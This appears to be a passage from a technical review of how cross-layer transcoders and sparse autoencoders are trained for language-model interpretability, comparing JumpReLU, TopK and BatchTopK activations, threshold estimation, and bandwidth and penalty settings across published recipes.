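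Published descriptions of these transcoders disagree about the activation function. Hanna and colleagues list all the sets they trained as ReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the Qwen3 transcoders and the CLTs as JumpReLU, although Piotrowski co-wrote both papers. They also measured L0 at one layer, two-thirds of the way through each model:

| Transcoders | Latents per layer | L0 at that layer | Latents that were ever active |
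|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, per-layer | 164K | 19 | 85% |
| Qwen3 4B, per-layer | 164K | 35 | 93% |
| Qwen3 8B, per-layer | 164K | 44 | 95% |
| Qwen3 14B, per-layer | 164K | 56 | 99% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLT | 16K | 9 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CLT | 32K | 7 | 99% |

A ReLU is a JumpReLU with a threshold of zero, so both labels can be right only if the stored thresholds are zero. Anyone who loads the weights needs to know which activation function to use. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried two on a set of Llama 3.2 1B transcoders whose release names none. The transcoder left 15% of the variance unexplained with TopK and 99% with ReLU. Without the right cut-off, many weak positive pre-activations enter the reconstruction and ruin it.

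Three of the five releases in Michael Hanna's *Qwen-3 Transcoders* collection (mwhanna) have "lowl0" in their names, which suggests that reaching a useful L0 took more than one attempt.

One case study addresses the objection that CLTs skip steps. Hanna and colleagues used a CLT with 2.5 million latents to trace how Gemma 2 2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained latents for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. The team then multiplied the Texas latents' activations by −4 and strongly activated latents for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The most likely next word changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. The CLT therefore kept an intermediate step that the model uses, at least on this prompt.

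BluelightAI's *Qwen3 Cross-layer Transcoders* cover two small base models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The "20k" in both release names is probably the number of latents per layer. Hansen's experiment with summed decoder lengths shows that the penalty was a tanh. The CLTs load into circuit-tracer, and BluelightAI built them to explore a model's latents with topological data analysis, which studies the shape of a dataset. In *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family*, it reports that clear and abstract latents were easier to find than in other groups' work, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

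### CLT-Forge

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a library that covers training, automated explanation of latents and attribution graphs. They use JumpReLU by default, with TopK as an option, and follow Anthropic's advice on initialisation and training. They wanted to make the existing method available to academic groups, so they did not test whether another activation function would work better.

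Their largest example is a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, about a million in total. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Across GPT-2 and Llama, they report that the CLTs explained about 70–80% of the variance, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. They also tried to optimise the replacement score directly, but training became unstable and the results were noisy.

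Because L0 varies under JumpReLU, CLT-Forge starts training with dense matrix multiplication and switches to a sparse kernel once L0 is low enough for the kernel to be faster. For a dictionary 32 times as wide as the activation vector, the break-even point is an L0 of about 100. The Llama run's L0 fell below that a third of the way through training.

The switch could affect the thresholds. If the backward pass also skips inactive latents, then when a latent is just below its threshold, the penalty still pushes the threshold up but the reconstruction error no longer pushes it down. L0 would then be lower than with dense computation at the same coefficient. Training one small CLT both ways would show whether this happens.

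### JumpReLU and two TopK variants in vision transformers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* Both versions use a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes each patch as a token, along with a class token that summarises the whole image. The patches are 32 by 32 pixels in ViT-B/32 and 16 by 16 in ViT-B/16.

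They compared three activation functions:

- JumpReLU, with Anthropic's tanh penalty on the joined decoder length.
- ReLU-TopK, which keeps the 128 largest positive pre-activations on each token.
- Abs-TopK, which keeps the 128 pre-activations furthest from zero, with their signs, so a latent can be negative.

The team trained every CLT for 10 epochs at the same learning rate, with a dictionary 16 times as wide as the activation vector. They measured reconstruction error, then replaced the MLPs in all 12 layers with the CLT and tested how well CLIP still classified images. In the table, R² is the share of variance explained. The last three columns give accuracy when the CLT replaces the MLP outputs for the class token alone, the patches alone, or all tokens, with the original model's accuracy in brackets.

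| Dataset and model | Activation | MSE | R² | Cosine | Class token | Patches | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, B/32 (61.65%) | JumpReLU | 0.0032 | 0.8894 | 0.9411 | 61.33 | 49.63 | 49.40 |
| | ReLU-TopK | 0.0024 | 0.9099 | 0.9525 | 61.74 | 51.12 | 51.12 |
| | Abs-TopK | 0.0030 | 0.8893 | 0.9418 | 61.43 | 48.68 | 48.41 |
| CIFAR-100, B/16 (65.97%) | JumpReLU | 0.0018 | 0.9366 | 0.9571 | 66.04 | 62.40 | 62.45 |
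| | ReLU-TopK | 0.0017 | 0.9369 | 0.9564 | 65.92 | 58.57 | 58.82 |
| | Abs-TopK | 0.0022 | 0.9202 | 0.9464 | 65.38 | 56.59 | 56.72 |
| COCO, B/32 (43.12%) | JumpReLU | 0.0026 | 0.8971 | 0.9456 | 43.12 | 39.04 | 38.60 |
| | ReLU-TopK | 0.0018 | 0.9119 | 0.9542 | 43.36 | 38.94 | 39.12 |
| | Abs-TopK | 0.0028 | 0.8934 | 0.9442 | 43.00 | 39.68 | 40.06 |
| COCO, B/16 (43.56%) | JumpReLU | 0.0011 | 0.9541 | 0.9715 | 43.62 | 42.72 | 43.00 |
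| | ReLU-TopK | 0.0012 | 0.9375 | 0.9609 | 43.62 | 42.00 | 42.08 |
| | Abs-TopK | 0.0026 | 0.8945 | 0.9336 | 42.76 | 35.46 | 34.16 |
| ImageNet-100, B/32 (80.42%) | JumpReLU | 0.0026 | 0.8976 | 0.9457 | 80.92 | 71.96 | 71.60 |
| | ReLU-TopK | 0.0022 | 0.8995 | 0.9473 | 80.86 | 68.74 | 68.90 |
| | Abs-TopK | 0.0036 | 0.8504 | 0.9209 | 80.26 | 60.26 | 60.26 |
| ImageNet-100, B/16 (84.34%) | JumpReLU | 0.0011 | 0.9505 | 0.9691 | 84.54 | 83.04 | 83.12 |
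| | ReLU-TopK | 0.0012 | 0.9450 | 0.9654 | 84.02 | 81.40 | 80.94 |
| | Abs-TopK | 0.0024 | 0.9081 | 0.9421 | 83.28 | 73.06 | 70.78 |

ReLU-TopK reconstructed best on ViT-B/32 for all three datasets. On ViT-B/16, JumpReLU was better on COCO and ImageNet-100 and practically tied on CIFAR-100. With every layer and token replaced, JumpReLU kept the highest accuracy in four of the six settings. Reconstruction error did not predict accuracy well. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/16, JumpReLU and ReLU-TopK had almost the same R², but JumpReLU's accuracy was 3.6 points higher.

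Replacing only the last five layers changed accuracy by at most about 1.5 points with any of the three, whichever tokens were involved. The large differences come from replacing early layers too, because each layer then receives inputs that contain errors from earlier layers.

The comparison can't show that JumpReLU is the better activation function, because it doesn't match L0. Chatzoudis and colleagues give $k = 128$ for the TopK variants but no L0 or sparsity coefficient for JumpReLU. Their penalty also averages the tanh over latents, whereas Anthropic's sums it. With about 12,000 latents per layer, the same coefficient would give a penalty about 12,000 times weaker. If the JumpReLU CLTs ended up with several hundred active latents per token, their better accuracy would be unsurprising.

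The team preferred CLTs to per-layer transcoders because CLTs show how much each earlier layer contributes to an output, not because they were more accurate. With ReLU-TopK on ViT-B/32 and everything replaced, per-layer transcoders were slightly more accurate on all three datasets, for example 70.10% against 68.90% on ImageNet-100.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also trains CLTs on vision transformers with JumpReLU and the tanh penalty, but changes the loss term that discourages dead latents. Anthropic's version is meant to penalise a latent only while it is below its threshold. The paper's term is minus the sum of all pre-activations, so it pushes every latent up by the same amount on every token, including those already active.

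### From BatchTopK to a fixed threshold

BatchTopK can't run on a single token as it was trained, because which latents are active depends on the other tokens in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues remove this dependence after training:

1. Run the trained model on a batch of $n$ tokens and keep the $n \times k$ largest activations.
2. Record the smallest positive activation among those kept.
3. Repeat for many batches and take the average of these minimums as $\theta$.
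4. From then on, apply JumpReLU with this $\theta$ to every latent.

If three batches have minimums of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, then $\theta$ is 1.0. A token with pre-activations of 2.4, 1.05 and 0.7 now has two active latents, whatever else is in the batch. Training doesn't need a gradient for $\theta$, so there is no bandwidth or sparsity coefficient to choose.

Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations better than JumpReLU did, but 16 was the only value of $k$ at which it harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU.

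Gao and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold in trained SAEs. The threshold performed as well as TopK at L0 values below the one used in training, but worse when it was lowered to activate more latents than in training. They also found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and adding a threshold afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty.

### Estimating a threshold for each latent

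The same idea can give each latent its own threshold, by averaging its smallest activation that survived selection over the batches in which it was active. Zhuo and colleagues did this for a CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base that used BatchTopK across all layers. With batch selection, the CLT had an L0 of 360 and left 26.98% of the variance unexplained. With the estimated thresholds, L0 fell to 289 and the unexplained variance rose to 29.04%.

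Zhuo and colleagues explain that latents tend to fire in bursts, and that batches where a latent never fires don't count towards its average. The estimate therefore comes from the batches where the latent was most active, which makes the threshold too high.

Rare latents would have this problem even without bursts. Suppose the true cut-off is 1 and a latent's surviving activations are evenly spread between 1 and 3. With $m$ survivors in a batch, the smallest is on average $1 + 2/(m+1)$:

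| Survivors per batch | Estimated threshold | Activations lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 9 | 1.20 | 10% |
| 99 | 1.02 | 1% |

A latent that is kept only once in a batch gets its average strength as its threshold, so it loses half its activations. This hardly affects the single threshold of Bussmann and colleagues, which uses the minimum over every activation kept in the batch. A batch of 8,192 tokens with 360 latents each has almost three million such values, and the smallest is practically equal to the cut-off.

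### Layerwise calibration in decode-clt

Curt Tigges's package decode-clt, documented as *Cross-Layer Coding*, estimates a threshold for each latent from its smallest selected pre-activations, then corrects the thresholds layer by layer. It also supports training with JumpReLU directly, mainly for experiments. Tigges recommends BatchTopK with a low $k$, starting at around 200, and aiming for a normalised error below 0.25, ideally below 0.10. His GPT-2 releases in *gpt2-clts* include converted models that selected latents within each layer and others that selected them across all layers.

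The calibration has three steps:

1. Measure the average L0 of each layer in the original BatchTopK model.
2. Multiply all the thresholds in one layer of the converted model by a common factor, and measure that layer's L0 again.
3. Lower the factor if L0 is too small and raise it if L0 is too large, halving the search range each time until L0 is close enough to the original.

Each encoder reads the original model's residual stream, so changing one layer's thresholds during this search doesn't affect the pre-activations of later layers. According to the documentation, the calibrated model often performs better than it did at the end of training.

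Multiplying a layer's thresholds by a common factor restores its L0 but not the balance between frequent and rare latents. Suppose the pre-activations in the earlier example are evenly spread between 0 and 3, and that frequent and rare latents each contribute 5 to a layer's L0 of 10. Thresholds of 1.02 and 2 reduce these contributions to 4.95 and 2.5. Multiplying both thresholds by about 0.66 brings the total back to 10, but the frequent latents now contribute 5.8 and the rare ones 4.2. The scaled thresholds admit weak activations of frequent latents that BatchTopK would have rejected, and still remove some activations of rare latents that it would have kept.

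Zhuo and colleagues do not describe a calibration of this kind. Their result is a reason for caution about the uncorrected estimate, but it is little evidence of how well a calibrated CLT would do.

### One shared threshold or one for each latent

A shared threshold is a reasonable choice when latents don't overlap. If their decoder directions also have length one and their pre-activations are accurate, the best threshold under an L0 penalty is $\sqrt{\lambda}$ for every latent, however often or strongly it activates. Learned thresholds become useful when latents overlap or when some have noisier pre-activations than others. A latent whose weak activations are mostly noise needs a high threshold, but raising a shared threshold would also remove useful weak activations from other latents.

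*Sparse but Wrong* describes this problem in BatchTopK SAEs, where the effective L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others at the same time. In its Gemma 2 2B runs, the BatchTopK threshold was much higher than the average JumpReLU threshold. The BatchTopK threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected, since a lower threshold lets more latents through. The JumpReLU thresholds instead rose with L0, perhaps partly to offset higher encoder biases.

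A CLT can use a shared cut-off and still have different thresholds. Zhuo and colleagues rank latents by a score, the pre-activation times the joined length of the latent's decoder vectors. A shared cut-off $\tau$ on the score is the same as giving each latent the threshold

$$\theta_i = \frac{\tau}{\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|}$$

This formula needs no separate average for each latent, so it would avoid the bias against rare ones. But its thresholds would vary only with decoder length, whereas a learned threshold can also reflect overlap and noise.

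### Which differences the comparisons isolate

Zhuo and colleagues' own method, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the 360 highest-scoring latents on each token, wherever in the model they are. It needs no threshold even after training, because the selection doesn't depend on other tokens. They compared it with three alternatives, and scored attribution graphs for the same 100 prompts:

| CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | L0 | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
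|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, quadratic penalty | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, 10 latents in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK, estimated thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The two TopK methods give the clearest comparison because they differ only in whether the model can move latents between layers. Allowing this lowered the unexplained variance slightly and raised the replacement score by 0.04. Cross-Layer TopK used up to 14 latents in the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, and fewer than one in the last layer. The JumpReLU CLT also moved latents towards the middle, using 1 to 28 per layer, so learned thresholds can produce a similar allocation without a fixed budget.

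The JumpReLU CLT differed from the TopK models in its activation function, penalty and treatment of dead latents, so its result can't be attributed to any one of these. It had the second-best replacement score, but this is also hard to interpret because it had 26% more active latents than Cross-Layer TopK.

Zhuo and colleagues also give faster training as a reason for fixing L0. On 128 GPUs, changing how the GPUs divide up the decoder made each training step 1.9 times as fast, even with a dense kernel. Switching to a sparse kernel raised the total speedup to 2.9 times. Much of the gain therefore doesn't come from skipping inactive latents.

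The effects of initialisation can also be mistaken for effects of the activation function. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with a million latents on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, TopK kept nearly all of them active. With JumpReLU and Anthropic's tanh penalty, 66% of the latents that didn't match a single MLP neuron ended up with very short decoder vectors. The two training programs also used different optimisers and learning rates, and the JumpReLU encoder vectors started about 20 times shorter than the TopK ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the lost latents to these short starting vectors combined with the sparsity penalty. If they are right, a JumpReLU run with the TopK initialisation should keep many more of its latents.

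## Bandwidth, scale and penalty settings compared across recipes

Google recommends a bandwidth of 0.001 and Anthropic recommends 2. Most of this 2,000-fold difference arises because the two companies scale activations differently. In the same units, Anthropic's bandwidth is about 33 times Google's at the width of Gemma 2 9B.

The table lists the main settings. θ is the starting threshold, ε is the bandwidth, and β₁ is the momentum setting of the Adam optimiser (0 means no momentum). A dash marks a setting with no confirmed value.

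| Recipe | Activation scale | θ | ε | Penalty | c | λ and its warm-up | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues | mean squared length 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | linear L0 | none | swept; 10,000 steps | 0 |
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | mean squared length 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | linear L0 | none | swept; 10,000 steps | 0 |
| January 2025 recipe, Anthropic | mean length √n | 0.1 or 1.1 | 2 | tanh | 4 | 10 to 20; whole run | 0.9 |
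| Anthropic's CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues | – | – | – | tanh | – | constant, or raised with CLT size | – |
| Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues | mean squared length 1 in each layer | 0.001 | 0.001 | quadratic L0 and frequency | none | –; 50,000 steps | 0 |
| CLT-Forge, Draye and colleagues | "approximately unit norm" | – | – | tanh | – | 2 or 12; gradual | 0.9 |
| Example in *Cross-Layer Coding* | from stored statistics | 0.03 | – | tanh | 1 | 0.001; – | – |
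| Transcoders by Shabalin and Piotrowski | – | 0.1 | 2 | tanh | 4 | 10; whole run | – |

Ameisen and colleagues refer readers to the January recipe for their general setup but changed some details, so its values for θ, ε and c may not apply to their CLTs. The example values in *Cross-Layer Coding* may not be Anthropic's either, even though the library implements the CLT from the circuit-tracing paper.

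### Converting between the two scales

Google divides the activations by a constant so that their mean squared length is 1, while Anthropic scales them so that their mean length is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in each vector. Moving from Google's scale to Anthropic's would multiply each activation vector by exactly $\sqrt{n}$ if they all had the same length. Their lengths vary, but a spread of 20% around the mean changes this factor by only about 2%.

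The other settings follow from this factor:

- Pre-activations grow by $\sqrt{n}$, so thresholds and bandwidths have to grow by $\sqrt{n}$ too.
- Squared errors grow by $n$, so $\lambda$ has to grow by $n$.
- The tanh penalty depends on $c$ times the strength of a latent, so $c$ has to shrink by $\sqrt{n}$.

Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 entries, so $\sqrt{n}$ is about 60. Google's bandwidth of 0.001 becomes 0.06 on Anthropic's scale, where Anthropic's own bandwidth of 2 is about 33 times as wide. Converting Anthropic's penalty settings to Google's scale changes $\lambda_S$ from 20 to 0.0056 and $c$ from 4 to 239.

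| Model | n | Google's ε on Anthropic's scale | Anthropic's ε relative to Google's | λ = 20 on Google's scale | c = 4 on Google's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.028 | 72 times | 0.026 | 111 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 0.048 | 42 times | 0.0087 | 192 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 0.060 | 33 times | 0.0056 | 239 |

Google and Anthropic start with similar thresholds but use very different windows. Google's starting threshold of 0.001 becomes 0.06 at this width, compared with 0.1 for Anthropic if θ starts at 0.1.

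The penalties are also more similar than one would expect from their coefficients. With Google's $\lambda$ of 0.0006, an isolated latent at a strength of 0.0245 reduces reconstruction error by as much as it adds to the penalty. With $c = 239$, the tanh is already flat at that strength, so the penalty for each active latent is nearly the full $\lambda$, as with L0. Anthropic's converted coefficient is still nine times Google's, but a flat tanh gives the encoder almost no gradient, so the pressure toward sparsity isn't necessarily nine times as strong.

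This comparison assumes that encoder directions have the same length in both recipes, since a pre-activation grows with the length of its encoder direction. Google fixes decoder directions at length one and starts the encoder as a copy of the decoder. Anthropic lets both lengths vary, and its decoder directions start at a length of about 0.58. For a latent that keeps this length, a window of 2 in the pre-activation covers 1.15 in effective activation, which makes it 19 times as wide as Google's rather than 33 times.

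In a CLT, this conversion also depends on the layer. Ameisen and colleagues initialize decoder entries from a range that narrows as the number of layers grows. In their 17-layer CLT, the joined decoder length starts at about 0.58 for a first-layer latent and about 0.14 for a last-layer latent. At least early in training, the same bandwidth covers a range of effective activations four times as wide at the first layer as at the last.

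### Whether λ keeps its meaning in wider models

Anthropic chose its scale so that a given $\lambda_S$ would be comparable across transformers of different sizes, but whether it is depends on how many latents are active.

Suppose an activation vector is the sum of 100 orthogonal latents of equal strength. On Anthropic's scale, each latent reduces the squared error by $n/100$, which is 7.7 for GPT-2 small and 36 for Gemma 2 9B. With $\lambda_S = 20$, turning off one of these latents would lower the loss in the small model and raise it in the large one. But if the number of active latents grows in proportion to $n$, each latent's contribution stays the same, so a given $\lambda_S$ has the same effect at any $n$.

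On Google's scale, each of the 100 latents removes 0.01 at any width. A fixed $\lambda$ therefore means the same thing as models get wider, provided L0 stays the same. Neither this assumption nor the other scale's is obviously right, so neither scale guarantees that a coefficient will transfer.

The coefficients in open code also depend on other choices, such as whether the squared error is summed or averaged. Anthropic sums it over all entries. A library that averages it over the 768 entries and 12 layers of GPT-2 small would need to divide $\lambda_S = 20$ by 9,216 to match, which gives about 0.002. This may explain why the example in *Cross-Layer Coding* uses 0.001, although its different $c$ and starting threshold also contribute.

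Draye and colleagues say they scale activations to approximately unit norm, but a length of one would fit their penalty coefficient of 12 poorly unless $c$ was very small. At that length, the MLP outputs in the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B would have a total squared length of about 16, so two strongly active latents, with a penalty of 12 each, would add more to the loss than a perfect reconstruction could remove. The finished CLT nevertheless had an average L0 of 22.5. Draye and colleagues describe their normalisation as similar to that of SAELens, whose JumpReLU examples use Anthropic's scale. On that scale the total would be about 33,000, which fits a coefficient of 12 much better.

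### The starting threshold and the window around it

The straight-through estimator's window is centered on the threshold and is as wide as the bandwidth. Google's starting threshold and bandwidth are both 0.001, so its window runs from 0.0005 to 0.0015 and contains only positive pre-activations. Anthropic's threshold is 0.1 and its bandwidth is 2, a threshold-to-bandwidth ratio of 0.05. Its window runs from −0.9 to 1.1, so nearly half of it lies below zero.

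Tokens with negative pre-activations then contribute to the threshold's gradient, although they provide no information about borderline cases. Few tokens have negative pre-activations at first, because Anthropic sets the encoder biases so that most pre-activations start just below the threshold. The number can rise as the encoder directions grow and the pre-activations spread out. The window excludes negative values only once the threshold reaches 1.

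This description holds only if the starting threshold is 0.1. If it is 1.1, as in a literal reading of Anthropic's note, the threshold is 0.55 times the bandwidth and the window runs from 0.1 to 2.1.

Open implementations tend to initialise the threshold at 0.1. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who follow the recipe with the same $c$ and ε, report initialising thresholds at log 0.1, or about −2.3. A JumpReLU threshold is positive, so this must be the stored logarithm of a threshold that starts at 0.1. SAELens also uses 0.1. The CLT-Forge paper and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which share some authors, also write the threshold as an exponential, but neither gives a starting value. Both apply the pre-act loss to the pre-activation, as *Sparse but Wrong* does.

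A rough calculation also suggests that 0.1 is a more sensible threshold than 1.1, though it can't prove which value Anthropic used. Anthropic starts with about 10,000 active latents per token and decoder directions of length 0.58. If the directions are random and each activation is barely above the threshold $\theta$, the first reconstruction has a length of about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.58 \times \theta$. With a threshold of 1.1, this is 64, slightly more than the length of a typical activation vector in Gemma 2 9B, so training would start from a large random error. With a threshold of 0.1, the length is only about 6.

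### How fast a threshold can move

The learning rate limits how far a threshold can move from its starting value. Both companies train the logarithm of the threshold with Adam, which divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size. If the gradient keeps the same sign and roughly the same size, the logarithm therefore moves by about one learning rate per step, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

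At Google's learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-5}$, a threshold takes about 14,300 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. Growing from 0.001 to the break-even strength of 0.0245 takes at least 46,000 steps, or 187 million tokens in batches of 4,096. Noisy gradients, which often change sign, increase the number of steps.

This helps explain the slow start described in *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, and why raising the coefficient $\lambda$ did not shorten it. A larger $\lambda$ gives the thresholds a larger gradient, but Adam cancels most of the increase. The calculation accounts for only part of the delay of about a billion tokens. Gradient noise could account for much of the rest.

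The limit matters more in short runs. The table assumes that each run stores the logarithm of its thresholds and uses its peak learning rate throughout:

| Run | Steps | Learning rate | Largest rise in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 4 billion tokens | 977,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | no practical limit |
| CLT-Forge, GPT-2 | 25,500 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 160 times |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders | 12,200 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 11 times |
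| SAELens run with Google's θ and ε | 30,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 4.5 times |

The last row comes from *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 123 million tokens. It set both the bandwidth and the starting threshold to 0.001, as Google does, but its run was more than 30 times shorter than the shortest in Gemma Scope. In a run that short, a threshold that starts at 0.001 could reach at most about 0.0045. The paper lists no activation scaling among its settings. If the activations kept their original size, a threshold of 0.0045 would be negligible, and any sparsity in these SAEs must have come almost entirely from the encoder.

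In Shabalin and Piotrowski's run, a threshold needed at least 11,500 of the 12,200 steps to rise from 0.1 to 1, so the window around it extended below zero for nearly the whole run. Their JumpReLU transcoders also relied heavily on the encoder for sparsity, which the tanh penalty makes possible.

### Settings that stayed the same at Google

Gemma Scope 2 uses the same bandwidth, starting threshold, learning rate, Adam settings and batch size as Gemma Scope, although Google changed the models and the penalty. Google could reuse these settings because the activations share a common scale. Lieberum and colleagues note that the raw lengths of activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so without a common scale a fixed bandwidth would have a different effect at each one.

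Sweeps over several layers and sites support a bandwidth of 0.001. Lieberum and colleagues found that larger bandwidths gave good sparsity but worse reconstruction. With smaller ones, the thresholds failed to train and the SAEs never became sparse. These sweeps predate Gemma 3 and the quadratic penalty. McDougall and colleagues kept the same bandwidth but report no new sweeps, so it still worked but may no longer have been the best choice.

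The quadratic and frequency penalties gave Google little reason to change the bandwidth, because both use the same density estimate as the linear penalty.

For models that span several layers, McDougall and colleagues scale each layer separately. They say this makes training more stable, especially when the starting weights come from single-layer models. Those weights, including the thresholds, were trained on activations of the same scale, so they need no rescaling in the combined model. Because the crosscoders and CLTs start from these trained thresholds, the starting threshold of 0.001 applies only to the single-layer models.

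### Settings that changed with the loss or the dictionary

Anthropic's recipe includes the scale $c$ only because its new penalty uses a tanh. The size of $\lambda$ depends partly on the penalty and partly on the units.

Both companies changed the warm-up when they changed the penalty, but the reasons are less certain. Google's original warm-up of 10,000 steps covers about 41 million tokens, or 1% of Gemma Scope's shortest runs. Gemma Scope 2 uses a longer warm-up, plausibly because the quadratic penalty has a steep initial slope. Anthropic raises $\lambda_S$ over the whole run and gives no reason for doing so. The penalty is therefore still growing while the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of training, so an SAE stopped early would have had a weaker penalty than the finished one.

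As the sparsity penalty gradually increased during training of CLT-Forge's GPT-2 model, L0 fell about a thousandfold to 10 and the number of dead latents rose. Explained variance peaked early, then declined to 75% as the penalty grew. The best reconstruction therefore came well before the CLT was sparse enough to be useful.

Dictionary size is the stated reason for only one change, the higher $\lambda$ for larger CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 18-layer model needed no such increase, so larger dictionaries do not always need a higher $\lambda$.

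CLT-Forge sets $\lambda$ to 2 for GPT-2, with 24,576 latents per layer, and to 12 for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536. This increase can't be attributed to the larger dictionary. Llama also has wider activations and more layers, so on Anthropic's scale the total squared length of its MLP outputs is about 3.6 times GPT-2's. Relative to that total, its coefficient is only 1.7 times as large. The final L0 values also differ, 10 for GPT-2 and 22.5 for Llama, so even this smaller increase may have other causes.

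Other differences between the companies' recipes occur together without depending on each other. Anthropic uses momentum and the tanh penalty, while Google uses neither, but the tanh penalty doesn't require momentum. *Multilingual Steering by Design* combined momentum with Google's narrow window. Momentum made little difference when Rajamanoharan's team tried it. This may be because Adam with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ spreads the effect of each gradient over roughly the next ten steps but leaves the total movement about the same.

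The learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ has spread in a similar way. Anthropic calls it a reasonable default but varies it with the size of the run. Draye and colleagues use it as the peak rate for two language models of very different sizes, and Chatzoudis and colleagues use it for every vision model, dataset and activation function in their comparison. Shared values like this one probably come more from copying than from repeated tuning.

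Anthropic's wide window is the hardest difference to explain, because the note gives no reason for it. A wide window may do less harm in Anthropic's recipe than in Google's because the encoder also receives sparsity gradients, so the result depends less on accurate threshold gradients. But the L0-penalty runs in *SynthSAEBench* showed that a wide window doesn't require the tanh penalty.

### A separate bandwidth for each latent

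Rajamanoharan has suggested giving each latent its own bandwidth, because a shared one is probably too narrow for some latents and too wide for others. It is hard to find a reliable way to adapt these bandwidths during training. Gemma Scope 2 still used one bandwidth for all latents, as did Shabalin and Piotrowski.

Density estimation offers a starting point. Silverman's rule of thumb sets the bandwidth in proportion to the spread of the data, and narrows it slowly as the number of samples grows. For a rectangular window, the rule gives a width of about

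$$\varepsilon_i \approx 3.7\,\sigma_i\,N^{-1/5}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of latent $i$'s pre-activations and $N$ is the number of tokens. A latent whose pre-activations vary twice as much gets a window twice as wide. A training program could track $\sigma_i$ with a running average at little cost.

If activations have no preferred direction and encoder directions have length one, pre-activations have a standard deviation of 1 on Anthropic's scale. For a single batch of 4,096 tokens, the rule then gives a width of 0.70, about twelve times Google's converted bandwidth for Gemma 2 9B. For one of Anthropic's batches of 32,768 tokens, it gives 0.46, about a quarter of Anthropic's bandwidth.

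Google's bandwidth of 0.001 makes more sense when judged over a whole training run. The rule would give that bandwidth for a sample of about 900 million tokens, and Gemma Scope trained each SAE on at least 4 billion. Rajamanoharan has similarly argued that a threshold moves so little at each step that noise averages out over many steps. By the same logic, a short run needs a larger bandwidth, so 0.001 is a poor choice for a run of 100 million tokens even when the activations have the right scale.

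The rule has a serious limitation here because it is designed to estimate the whole distribution well, assuming a bell curve, whereas training uses the density only at the threshold. For a rare latent, nearly all pre-activations come from tokens where its concept is absent. Their spread determines $\sigma_i$, but it may be a poor guide to how wide the window should be around a threshold far out in the tail. One reader of the JumpReLU paper proposed pooling tokens from several recent steps, which would reduce the noise without widening the window, although the latents would change between those steps.

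Anthropic's recipe already varies the window between latents, though not by design, because latents with longer decoder directions have wider windows in effective activation. When Hansen changed the penalty in the Qwen3 CLTs, the decoder lengths became more varied, so the effective window widths would have too. But decoder length doesn't measure how many tokens lie near the threshold, so there is no reason to expect these windows to suit their latents better than a constant one.
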